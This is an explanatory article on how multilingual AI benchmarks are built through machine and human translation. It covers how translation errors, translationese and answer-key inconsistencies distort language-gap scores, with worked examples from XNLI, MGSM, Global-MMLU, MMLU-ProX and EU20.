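# Building multilingual AI benchmarks by translation and native-speaker annotation

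## What a multilingual benchmark compares

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the responses, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A multilingual benchmark tests a model in more than one language. Developers publish the scores to show how well a model works for people who do not write to it in English, and researchers use the scores to find the languages in which it does badly.

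A benchmark is made up of items. Each item consists of a question, any answer options, and an answer key, which is the answer that counts as correct. The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. In a parallel benchmark, each item exists in several languages, and the builders intend every version to have the same meaning, so the Thai version of question 12 should differ from the French version only in language.

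Most builders obtain parallel items by translating English ones. Writing new items means finding and training question writers in every language, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) judged unrealistic when they built *XNLI*. They also chose translation because speakers of different languages may have slightly different intuitions about how to complete a writing prompt, and separate groups of writers would therefore have produced somewhat different tests.

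Translating the same items into every language also seems to make scores comparable. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), a study of an early multilingual model, says that XNLI allows comparison across languages because it uses the same sentences in each one. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for its benchmark in 61 languages, and contrasts it with tests such as ArabicMMLU, whose culturally grounded Arabic questions have no matching items in other languages. The argument holds only if the translated items are equivalent, and translation quality can vary from one language to another.

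### One item from source to score

MuBench includes an item from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The task is to find the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, with 0, 4, 2 and 6 as options A to D. The degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to write any number built from those three roots by ordinary arithmetic. Since √18 is 3√2, the third root adds nothing. Every such number is a rational number plus rational multiples of √2, √3 and √6, which makes four coefficients, so the correct answer is B.

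To translate an item like this, Han and colleagues first put tags around each part so that a program could tell the question from the options. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate the whole block, and repeated the translation if a tag came back missing or damaged. GPT-4o next translated the result back into English and rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the meaning remained. It separately rated whether the translation's wording was natural and free of stray English. Han and colleagues retranslated items with low ratings, then checked for items whose correct answer might change with the reader's culture. When they dropped an item in one language, they dropped it in all 61, which kept the sets identical but removed about 12% of the MMLU material.

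Projects involve people at different stages of translation. Han and colleagues had human raters score 2,000 samples in each of 15 languages after machine translation was complete. Other projects have native speakers correct the machine translations (post-editing) or hire translators to work directly from the English.

The Thai version of the field-extension item uses root signs where the English has "sqrt", while the Tamil version keeps "sqrt". Both keep the Latin letters A to D for the answer options. The answer key is still B, which remains correct as long as the four numbers stay in the same order.

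The model then receives the question, the options and an instruction to answer with a letter. A scorer (the rule, program or model that determines whether a response matches the key) checks the response for the letter and records 1 for B and 0 for anything else. The model's score in Thai is the average of these values over all the Thai items. The instruction around a Thai question can be in Thai or in English. Han and colleagues built both versions and note that English instructions often raise scores, since models tend to follow them better.

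### Translated benchmarks since 2018

XNLI tests natural language inference, in which a system must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 English sentence pairs and hired professional translators to translate them into 14 other languages, for a total of 112,500 pairs. They copied the labels from the English pairs to the translations.

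That shortcut can leave a translated example with the wrong label. In one English pair, "upright" followed from "standing". The Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing", but the label was still "implies". Conneau and colleagues had trouble finding such a case and took this as a sign that they are rare. They also asked two bilingual annotators to label 100 examples each in English and in French without seeing the original labels. The annotators matched the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This is some reassurance about French, though a sample of that size could easily miss a real drop of several points. It doesn't test the Chinese translations, where the known error occurred.

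MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) followed in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). Professional translators put 250 English word problems for schoolchildren into ten languages, from German to Telugu. The translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and their agency compared their work with the output of popular translation services. The best model at the time, Google's PaLM, averaged 55% in its best setting. By early 2025, models had little room left to improve on MGSM. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists OpenAI's small o3-mini model at 89.3% and argues for harder problems. Researchers have since corrected faults in MGSM, so the old scores are mainly of historical interest.

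Researchers had meanwhile turned to MMLU. The most widely used multilingual version was ChatGPT's translation into 26 languages. In 2024 OpenAI released MMMLU, professionally translated into 14 languages, and a group led by Cohere Labs released Global-MMLU, which covers 42. According to *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), these are the English original, 14 languages with professional translation or post-editing (ten of them taken from MMMLU), 11 to which volunteers and other community members contributed, and 16 that are machine-translated.

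Laboratories still report scores on this family of tests. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) complained in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* that some descriptions of leading models report only translated MMLU as a measure of multilingual ability. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports two multilingual tests. On Global-MMLU, the model averaged 94.0% over the 42 languages, compared with 93.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 89.0% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

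These scores are close to the maximum. They are also averages over 42 languages, so a low score in one language can go unnoticed. A language at 75% would lower the average by less than half a point. The average also doesn't show how far any single language is behind English.

### The language gap and what can produce it

The usual measure of that distance is the language gap, a model's score in English minus its score in another language on the same items. A model that scores 90% in English and 84% in Hindi has a gap of 6 percentage points.

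The 6-point gap may reflect the test procedure as well as the model's ability in Hindi. Ability often accounts for part of a gap, since a model may lack vocabulary in a language or fail to use facts in that language that it can produce in English. But the MGSM results from 2022 show how much the gap also depends on procedure. The researchers tested PaLM on the same problems in three ways: with worked steps in the language of the question, with worked steps in English, and with the question first translated into English by Google Translate. PaLM's English score was 62.4% in all three.

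| Language of the question | Gap, steps in that language | Gap, steps in English | Gap, question machine-translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.2 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Swahili | 27.2 | 18.0 | 11.2 |

The Swahili gap falls by more than half although the model and the problems stay the same. In the first column, the gap measures reading Swahili, doing arithmetic and writing out the reasoning in Swahili together. In the last column, the model reads no Swahili, and the remaining gap includes the effect of any Google Translate errors.

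The choice of test matters about as much. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4o on their translations of several English benchmarks and compared its average score on each with its score in English. The average was lower by 1.6 points on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, by 2.3 on MMLU and by 11.2 on an inference test like XNLI, so no single one of these figures can be taken as GPT-4o's language gap.

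Several other things can widen or narrow a gap without any change in the model. A translation error, meaning a fault introduced by the translation, can make a question harder or impossible to answer, or leave it readable but make the answer key wrong, as "sitting upright" did. MGSM's builders kept every answer in the digits 0 to 9, knowing that some scripts have their own digits. A scorer that recognises only 0 to 9 will fail a model that writes the right number in Bengali digits. Register, the form of a language that suits the situation and the person addressed, can also affect the gap. English has one word for "you" where German has *du* and *Sie*, so a German translator has to choose between them. If a model responds differently to the two, that choice affects its score.

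Local content is harder to classify because the translation may be correct. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% were culturally sensitive, meaning that they require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the regional tags, 64.5% were for North America. One question asks about voting behaviour in the United States, and another requires understanding the phrase "Mom & Pop" for a small family business. A perfect Swahili translation of the voting question still tests knowledge of American elections, and a model may do worse on it in Swahili because Swahili texts seldom discuss them. The gap is then real, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle the questions that Swahili speakers are likely to ask.

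Kocmi and colleagues list contamination among the common problems of multilingual benchmarks. A model trained on the English items and their answer keys has an advantage in English that may not carry over to the translations.

Scores also vary by chance. On a 250-item test such as MGSM, a model with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so it could easily score 88% or 92% depending on which items the test includes. Global-MMLU has about 14,000 items per language, which cuts the standard error to about a quarter of a point. In the table above, Thai's lead over German in the first column is small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in the Swahili gap is much too large.

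In testing, validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the same data can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Suppose two models take the same Thai test and one scores 10 points higher. Both faced the same mistranslations, so the result is fairly good evidence that the higher-scoring model is better in Thai. If either model scores lower in Thai than in English, that is much weaker evidence that it is worse in Thai, because the English test did not have those mistranslations. A score gap is valid evidence of a difference in ability only to the extent that its other causes are absent, small relative to the gap, or known well enough to subtract.

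### How defective items create a gap

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect of bad items can be. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on sound items. Let *d* be the share of items that are defective, through a mistranslation or a wrong key for example, and let *r* be the rate at which the model's answers to those items count as correct. The sound items make up a share 1 − *d* of the test, so

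observed accuracy = (1 − *d*)*A* + *dr*.

Take a model that is equally good in two languages, with *A* = 0.90 in both. Suppose that it can only guess on defective items, which with four options gives *r* = 0.25. In the first language 2% of the items are defective, and in the second 10%. The scores are

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.887

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.835

The gap is 5.2 percentage points, and none of it is ability.

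When *A* and *r* are the same in both languages, the false gap equals the difference in *d* multiplied by (*A* − *r*). Faults already in the English original (source anomalies) mostly cancel out, because a faithful translation carries them into every language, raising *d* in all of them. The false gap is larger for better models. With *A* = 0.50, the same two tests would give a false gap of only 2 points, because a weak model's accuracy drops less on faulty items. As models improve, the part of a gap that comes from ability may shrink while the part that comes from faulty items grows.

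*r* depends on the kind of defect. A garbled question may leave the model guessing. A wrong answer key is worse for a strong model, which picks the right answer and so loses the point nearly every time. With *r* at zero, the gap in the example rises to 7.2 points. If a translation is clumsy but its meaning is clear, *r* stays near *A*.

There are reasons to expect *d* to differ somewhat between languages, although a benchmark's label doesn't show by how much. Global-MMLU mixes professional, community and machine translation, and Singh and colleagues found notable differences in model performance between human-translated and machine-translated data. Professional translations vary in quality too. When Han and colleagues had people rate how well 100 MMMLU items in each of nine languages kept their meaning, the German and French translations averaged 5.00 out of 5, the Chinese 4.31 and the Japanese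 4.13. Stricter raters could explain some of the gap, since Han and colleagues' own Japanese translations scored a similar 4.24.

Under this formula, scores near the ceiling are hard to use for ranking languages or models. A model with perfect ability, *A* = 1, scores 1 − *d*(1 − *r*), which is 92.5% on a test with 10% defective items and *r* = 0.25. Anthropic's average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU would fit equally well a model that fails 6% of the items on a test with no defects and a model that answers every sound item correctly on a test with 8% defective items.

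## Keeping the meaning of a question in translation

The share of defective items, *d*, depends largely on whether each translated question keeps the meaning of the English one. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, collected examples of lost meaning from EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 official EU languages.

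### Translation errors, source anomalies and translationese

Some translation errors change the meaning of a question. In one part of MMLU, the model reads about someone's behaviour and decides whether it was morally wrong. The French version translates the answer "Wrong" as *Faux*, which means "false", so the options are about truth rather than morals. The Slovene translation of a problem from GSM8K, the English set of school maths problems behind MGSM, changed feet and cubic feet to metres and cubic metres, which made the calculation invalid. In the Danish translation of a science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In each case, a model solved the English item and failed the translated one.

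Other errors are easy to overlook. A French medical question describes a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts but later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. A Danish maths problem converts "2 miles" to "3 km", which would be reasonable in a newspaper, but the answer key is based on the number 2.

The English version of an item in ARC, a set of school science questions, has "terrestrial plants" where the writer meant "planets". The German version keeps the error as *terrestrische Pflanzen*, so a reviewer who reads only the German might blame the translation. In another ARC item, the Danish version replaces the odd English phrase "rate of speed" with the ordinary Danish word for speed. Such source anomalies cancel out in comparisons between languages only if every translation keeps them. When a translator repairs one, the item becomes easier in that language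 than in English.

Translationese is harder to spot than a mistranslation because nothing in it is wrong. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an MMLU question about an English landscape painter who "created a poetic sense of" changing atmospheric effects. Microsoft's Azure Translator translated the phrase word for word as *creó un sentido poético de*, which a Spanish reader can understand but probably would not have written. Azure also mistranslated the correct answer, John Constable, as "Juan Alguacil" (*alguacil* is a Spanish word for a constable). It left the other three painters' names in English, and GPT-4 chose one of them, Joshua Reynolds.

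Some questions lose their meaning however they are translated. Another MMLU item asks what people meant by the "American multiplication table", an old expression for the growth of the US population. Spanish has no such expression, and a translator who explained it would give away the answer. Azure and ChatGPT both translated the phrase literally, and GPT-4 answered both versions incorrectly.

### Methods of translation

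The cheapest method is to let a program translate everything. Older projects often sent the program one sentence or one field at a time. A system that receives the single word "Wrong", without the story it refers to, has no way of knowing that a moral judgment is needed. Language models can take in the whole item along with instructions about it, and builders can ask them for several versions. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, used a procedure called T-RANK:

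1. A model translates the item several times, for example with five different prompts.
2. A judge model ranks the five candidates by quality. It does this five times, with the candidates in a different order each time, because such judges tend to favour whatever they see early.
3. The judge sees all five again and corrects the winner, using the others for comparison.

The method takes eleven model calls per item. A judge model from a different company compared the new translations with the Ukrainian version of Global-MMLU. It preferred the new translation for 8,750 of 14,042 items and the Global-MMLU translation for 2,016. But if a model misinterprets the English, all five candidates may share the error, and ranking them won't correct it.

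Post-editors, who correct the program's output, readily find garbled grammar, untranslated words and mistranslated names like Juan Alguacil. They can miss a sentence that reads well but has the wrong meaning, like the Danish stopping-time question, unless they compare every line with the English. They also tend to keep acceptable wording that they would not have chosen, so translationese remains. Post-editing is slow, so builders often do it for only part of a benchmark. In a volunteer project that Plaza and colleagues describe, more than 60 people took two months to check a third of the items in Spanish versions of several benchmarks. Yukhymenko and colleagues estimate that people corrected about 20% of the machine-translated text in Global-MMLU.

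Professional translators who start from the English read the whole question before choosing a word, so a competent one would not write *Faux* under a moral question. But they may lack the subject knowledge for an item on contract law or formal logic, and a lone translator's misreading goes straight into the benchmark. XNLI's professional translators produced "sitting upright", and MGSM's also made errors. The label "professional" is not always reliable either. Hindi speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) thought MMMLU's Hindi looked like old machine translation and preferred a new version by Google's Gemini.

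Back-translation lets benchmark builders check a translation they cannot read. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the text back into English, and the builders compare the two English versions. The psychologist Richard Brislin described the method for cross-cultural research in 1970. Han and colleagues used an automated form of it to check meaning in MuBench.

Comparing a back-translation with the original exposes many changes of fact. EU20's French version of one history question changed the years 600 to 1450 from CE to BCE, and an English back-translation would show the error. *Faux* is harder to catch, because a back-translator could reasonably translate it as "Wrong", which would hide the error. The literal Spanish for "American multiplication table" would translate back into exactly the same English, so the comparison would show no problem. Translationese also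 passes easily, because text that follows English word order is the easiest to translate back into English. Selecting translations by how closely their back-translations match the original may even favour it.

For these reasons, survey researchers have largely moved away from back-translation. In guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) write that it no longer fits current translation research and recommend translating as a team. Plaza and colleagues suggest a narrower use for it in AI benchmarks. If a model answers an item correctly in English but incorrectly in Spanish, the builder translates the Spanish back into English and tests the model on the result. If the model fails again, the translation is the likely cause.

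Large school assessments use double translation with reconciliation. Two translators translate the text independently, and a third person compares their versions and decides on the final one. Where the two disagree, the reconciler knows that the English is ambiguous or that one of them misread it. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, supplies its questions in both English and French and recommends translating once from each, so that comparing the two translations can reveal ambiguity in either source. Independent verifiers then check each country's version, and a field trial with students identifies questions that produce odd results. Even this process can miss a fault in the source text or a phrase that both translators render literally.

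Double translation is also among the methods in the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Five of its 18 guidelines cover test development, and four cover confirmation, which means collecting evidence after translation that the versions work in the same way. AI benchmark builders seldom collect much of this evidence. PISA also has far fewer questions than MMLU, and double-translating MMLU's 14,000 questions into dozens of languages would be very expensive.

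### The MMLU-ProX workflow

Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *MMLU-ProX* to get most of the benefit at a lower cost. It contains 11,829 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options, in 29 languages, including the original English.

Before translation, four specialists spent about 20 hours cleaning the English questions. They removed duplicates and fixed words that had run together, inconsistent symbols and answer options that did not fit their question. Fixing an error once in the English prevents it from appearing in some translations but not others.

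Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated each item. It was instructed to keep formulas, program code and currency symbols unchanged, and to translate the names of units without altering the numerical relationships. It then compared its translation with the English, commented on the faults and revised the text accordingly. A model from another company checked the result, in case Claude had made the same kind of mistake throughout. OpenAI's o3 checked Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, and GPT-4.1 checked the other languages. They flagged only items with serious discrepancies, which people then reviewed and translated by hand.

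Finally, Xuan and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of 14 disciplines and hired two professional translators for each of 15 languages to rate the translations. The translators, all native speakers, scored accuracy, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5. If both gave a discipline less than 3 on any of these, the team retranslated all of that discipline's questions into that language. This happened once, with law in Yoruba. The full project cost nearly $80,000, and the expert ratings took more than 400 hours.

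The average accuracy rating was 4.90 in Korean and 4.70 in Chinese, but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Different people rated each language, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but translation seems to have been less accurate in some of the languages with the least text available for training models. Models also tend to score lowest on MMLU-ProX in these languages, and translation errors in the questions may account for part of those low scores.

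The sample of 280 questions per language is about 2.4% of the benchmark. It can reveal serious problems across a discipline, as it did for Yoruba law, but it is too small to find scattered errors. If 5% of the questions in a discipline are faulty, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Experts rated no questions in 13 of the translated languages.

### Marking errors and estimating quality

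An average rating of 4.06 doesn't show which questions are wrong. For that, translation researchers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system for marking individual errors. The annotator highlights the faulty words, assigns them a category such as omission, mistranslation or grammar, and decides how serious the error is. In a common scoring scheme, every sentence starts with a perfect score and loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Thellmann and colleagues count an error as major if it changes the meaning, can mislead or seriously harms understanding. *Faux* would be a major error, while an awkward phrase that keeps the meaning would usually be minor.

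MQM marking needs trained people who know both languages, so builders often replace or supplement it with automatic estimates. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. It normally compares the translation with the English and a human reference translation. Quality estimation does the same job without the reference, which a builder of a new benchmark usually doesn't have. According to *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), the uses of quality estimation include choosing the best of several candidate translations and sorting texts by how much post-editing they need. The paper also found that the shift to translating with language models has changed how reliable the established predictors are.

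Builders can also ask a language model to do the MQM marking. In *PISA-BENCH*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate 122 English PISA questions into five languages and mark the errors, then asked a native speaker of each language to check 50 of the items. GPT-4 found between 10 and 21 critical mistakes per language, while the native speakers, who used a different definition of "critical", found none. The two sources also disagreed about which language had the best translations. GPT-4 rated 77% of the Spanish items error-free, its highest figure, and 66% of the Chinese. The native speakers rated 76% of the Spanish items error-free, their lowest figure, and 86% of the Chinese. With only one reader per language, a strict Spanish reader could explain some of this, but ratings that conflict like this are still a poor basis for deciding which language needs more repair.

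*XQ-MEval* (2026) provides a more controlled test. It starts with 102 English sentences that have good translations in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Lao and Sinhala. GPT-4o inserted major errors of four kinds (additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words), and native speakers removed the insertions that had not worked. These errors can be combined to produce, for example, a French and a Lao translation with exactly three major errors each, which should get the same score under MQM.

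Most of the nine automatic measures the creators tested gave noticeably different scores to equally bad translations in different languages. For each level of quality, the creators calculated the standard deviation of the scores across languages as a percentage of the mean. For COMET, this was 2.5% when translations had one error and 7.6% when they had five. For xCOMET, a version that also marks where the errors are, it rose from about 10% to 29%. A builder who retranslates everything below a fixed score will therefore reject sound items in one language and keep faulty ones in another. The check then creates the differences in *d* between languages that it was supposed to prevent.

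The proposed remedy is to put each language on its own scale. If μ is the average score in a language and σ the standard deviation, both measured on translations of known quality, the adjusted score is

*z* = (score − μ) / σ.

The adjustment made the measures agree somewhat better with the known number of errors. For COMET, the rank correlation for individual translations across the nine languages rose from 0.42 to 0.48, so most of the disagreement remained. The inserted errors are also artificial, and the four kinds make up a little under half of the errors in existing MQM data. Automatic estimates are still useful within one language for deciding which items a person should read first, and *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) recommends this use after an automated audit of EU20.

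### How far translation errors lower scores

Many translation errors do no harm, because a model can often infer the intended meaning of a clumsy question. To measure the damage, Thellmann and colleagues linked the errors in EU20 to models' answers.

Thellmann and colleagues first needed a way to find errors in bulk. Professional translators and linguists, one for each of nine languages, marked errors in 25 items per language, or 225 in total. Five automatic systems marked the same items, and each received an F1 score for how well its marks matched the human ones. F1 combines the share of a system's marks that are correct with the share of the human marks that it found, and a perfect match scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best with 0.55, and its results ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovene.

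The 225 items served only to test the automatic systems. The main analysis covers 651 item-language pairs (one item in one language is a pair) from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, with error marks from the automatic systems. Eight openly available models with between 6 and 111 billion parameters answered the items in translation and in English, which gave 4,993 translated answers to analyse. Thellmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to them:

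P(correct in translation) = σ(β₁*T* + β₂*S* + β₃*E* + *C*).

*T* is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. *S* is 1 if GPT-5.2 judged that the English original has a source anomaly. *E* is 1 if the model being tested answered the English version correctly. *C* stands for adjustments for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ measures how much less likely a correct answer is when the translation has an error, with everything else in the formula equal. Thellmann and colleagues converted it into percentage points and repeated the analysis with only the items that the model had solved in English.

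| System that marked the errors | Match with human marks (F1) | Loss per flawed item, all items | Loss per flawed item, solved in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 6.8 points | 9.0 points |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 4.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 6.7 points | 9.6 points |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.13 | 7.5 points | 10.7 points |

When the four language models did the marking, a translation error was associated with a loss of about 6 to 8 points, or 6 to 11 on items that the model had solved in English. Source anomalies were associated with a loss of about 3.5 points, but in the analysis of all items this could be due to chance.

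GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated observations. With a loss of 6.8 points on flawed items, the overall loss is about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.8). The models answered 73% of these items correctly in English and 59% in translation, so translation errors would account for roughly three tenths of the 14-point language gap. Most flawed items stay answerable, since the loss on them would be several times larger if a model could only guess.

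The 4.3-point figure is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the loss per flawed item runs from 3.1 to 10.6 points, which puts the overall loss between 2 and 7 points. Thellmann and colleagues also used the fitted formula to predict each model's score if no translation had an error. With GPT-5.2's marks, the predicted gains were only 2.0 to 2.5 points and could have been zero. With Mistral-Large's marks, they were 3.6 to 4.6 points.

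These predictions left the ranking of the eight models almost unchanged. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard built on translated items can rank models correctly while understating how good they all are. But the formula uses a single β₁ for all eight models, which assumes that an error lowers each model's score about equally. Rankings could hardly change under that assumption, so the result is weak evidence about models that differ in how well they handle flawed questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites earlier research in which features of translated text did change rankings.

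The study is also correlational. Long or technical questions give a translator more chances to go wrong, and they may be harder for a model in Estonian than in English for other reasons. Controlling for the English answer removes only part of that problem. Each language had one human annotator, so we don't know how closely two professionals would have agreed. The automatic systems' agreement on which of the 225 items contained an error was only 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five sets of marks still point to a loss, which is some reassurance. The results come from one translation service and EU languages, and the models are well below the current frontier.

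In an older and much smaller study, Plaza and colleagues (2024) corrected faulty translations to test more directly whether they caused wrong answers. They tested GPT-4 on 1,194 MMLU questions about philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous topics, in English and in two Spanish versions machine-translated by Azure and ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Azure's Spanish. After two experts reviewed these questions and corrected the faulty translations, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly. ChatGPT's Spanish had 57 such questions, and GPT-4 answered roughly a quarter of them correctly after the corrections. Across subjects and versions, this share ranged from 9.5% for philosophy in ChatGPT's Spanish to 63.6% for miscellaneous questions in Azure's.

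Over the full set of questions, the repairs raised GPT-4's accuracy by 2.8 points on Azure's translation and by a little over 1 point on ChatGPT's. They would have reduced the language gap in Azure's version from 4.0 to 1.2 points. These figures probably overstate the effect, since GPT-4 might have got some of the repaired questions right on a second attempt without any repair, as Plaza and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't look for errors that made a question easier. Both GPT-4 and the translation tools are now outdated, but the size of the loss is similar to what Thellmann and colleagues found two years later.

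### When translated questions are too easy

Translationese may push scores the other way. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares versions of XNLI and of Belebele, a reading test available in 122 language varieties. Twenty-five models answered the same items in English, in each benchmark's own human translation and in a new translation by a language model.

| Benchmark | English | Human translation | Language-model translation |
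|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Average scores were higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. The language gap shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1 on Belebele and from 10.0 to 4.1 on XNLI. The proposed explanation is that language models stay close to the English when they translate, and that such text is easier for other models than text a person wrote or translated. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) raises the same concern about Chinese benchmarks, where a model may be recognising traces of English that survived translation. If so, the smaller gap is misleading, because people who write to a model in Chinese don't write translated English.

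But a translation with fewer errors would also raise scores, and XNLI's human translations do contain errors. Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four benchmarks into up to eight eastern and southern European languages. Mid-sized models scored higher on the new versions than on the existing ones, by 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.4 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a word refers to. The researchers took the increase as evidence of better translation. One of their comparisons fits that view, since models did better on a professional Bulgarian translation of Winogrande than on the automated one, which should have been easier if only closeness to English mattered. The scores alone can't settle the question. Native speakers would have to mark the errors in both versions, so that researchers could compare only the items that are error-free in both.

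The two effects can also offset each other. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, translated four tests of inference, paraphrase and common sense into 198 languages with NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200. In languages that already had a human translation, model accuracy on the two versions differed by only 2.6 points on average, and they concluded that machine translation was an acceptable substitute. Some individual differences were much larger. An older model, XLM-R, scored 74% on the machine-translated Swahili version of XNLI and 70% on the human one, while in Chinese it scored 74% and 79%. On a story-completion test in Burmese, another model fell from 94% to 86%. The average difference can be small because translation errors lower some scores while translationese raises others. These tests also consist of short sentences,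 which leave less room for error than a long MMLU question, and Choenni and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for more complicated tasks.

The same group was more cautious in the later *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025), which again covered four tasks and 198 languages. They describe machine translation as not yet fully reliable for evaluating multilingual models, but too useful to ignore. Both papers find that existing benchmarks overstate how well models perform in low-resource languages, those with little training text. In the 2024 version, one model averaged 63% on a common-sense test in the low-resource languages that the original benchmark included, and 54% when the translations added many more such languages. The score may have dropped because the original languages were unusually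 easy for the model, or because NLLB translates worse into the added languages, most of which had no human translation of the test to check against.

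## Keeping answer options and answer keys consistent

A multiple-choice item needs well-translated options as well as a well-translated question, because the model has to choose between the options and the builders usually copied the answer key from the English. Errors like XNLI's "sitting upright" can occur in more places in these items, since translation can change any of the four or more options independently.

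### Three levels of key consistency

An answer key can match the English original at three levels:

1. The letter is the same. If the English key is D, the Slovene key is D.
2. The options have the same meanings. The Slovene text beside D, and beside every other letter, means the same as the English.
3. The answer is still the only correct one. A well-informed Slovene reader would choose D and reject the others.

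A program can compare the answer-key letters of a whole benchmark in seconds, but a person who reads both languages has to compare the meanings of the options. Someone who knows the subject also has to solve the translated item without seeing the key to confirm that the answer is still the only correct one.

Thellmann and colleagues found an MMLU item in EU20's Slovene version that has the same answer key as the English but different options. The question describes two situations, and each option gives a moral verdict on both. Option 3 should be "Not wrong, Wrong" and option 4 "Not wrong, Not wrong", but in Slovene both are *Ni napačno, ni napačno* ("not wrong, not wrong"). If the key is option 3, the correct answer is missing. If it is option 4, the correct answer appears twice, but only one copy is scored as correct. If it is option 1 or 2, a model can still answer correctly.

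A key can also become wrong even when every option keeps its meaning. Suppose a question asks how old people must be to buy beer, with 16, 18, 20 and 21 as options and 21 as the key. A flawless French translation will have the wrong key for a reader in France, where the age is 18.

### Options that change or lose their context

Translation can erase the difference between two options. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat had language models translate ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, with a generic prompt and looked for such cases. One item depends on the difference between an observation, a prediction, a conclusion, a theory and a hypothesis, so translating two of these terms with the same everyday word creates duplicate options. In a genetics item, the options are R, rr, Rr and RR,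 and different gene combinations can look identical in scripts without capital letters, such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses. Losing "except" from a question is worse, because the distractors become correct answers and the key becomes wrong.

Other faults come from translating the question and the options separately. Many exam questions list statements numbered I, II and III and offer options such as "Only I". Yukhymenko and colleagues found that an existing Ukrainian translation of MMLU had turned this option into *Тільки я*, "only me", because the translation program translated the Roman numeral as the English pronoun.

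Winogrande depends even more on the options matching the question. Its items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences, each with a blank and the same two options. A small change in wording reverses the answer. In English, both options also appear in the sentence. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) compares a human translation with two machine translations by OpenAI models. The machine translations usually put the options in the nominative, the dictionary form, even where the sentence used another case. Paired sentences often differed in wording beyond the intended change, and sometimes their options differed too. If a model answers the two sentences differently, it may be responding to these accidental differences rather than to the word that should decide the answer.

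*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) reports that when a language model translated a physics test into several languages with non-Latin scripts, it replaced some of the Latin option letters with local characters. If B is replaced, an answer key of B matches no option until someone converts the labels. Other items are only partly translated. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a review of tests in Icelandic, describes an ARC item that is half in English and has the wrong Icelandic word for "protist". The review also recommends discarding the machine-translated Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short text, because it is so flawed.

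### Grammar that gives the answer away

In one Winogrande item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, and the model has to choose which was not ruined. MuBench's Ukrainian version uses the neuter verb form *було* ("was"). The Ukrainian word for "bed" is neuter and the word for "blanket" is feminine, so the verb agrees only with "bed", the correct answer. A model can therefore answer correctly without any common sense about wine and bedding.

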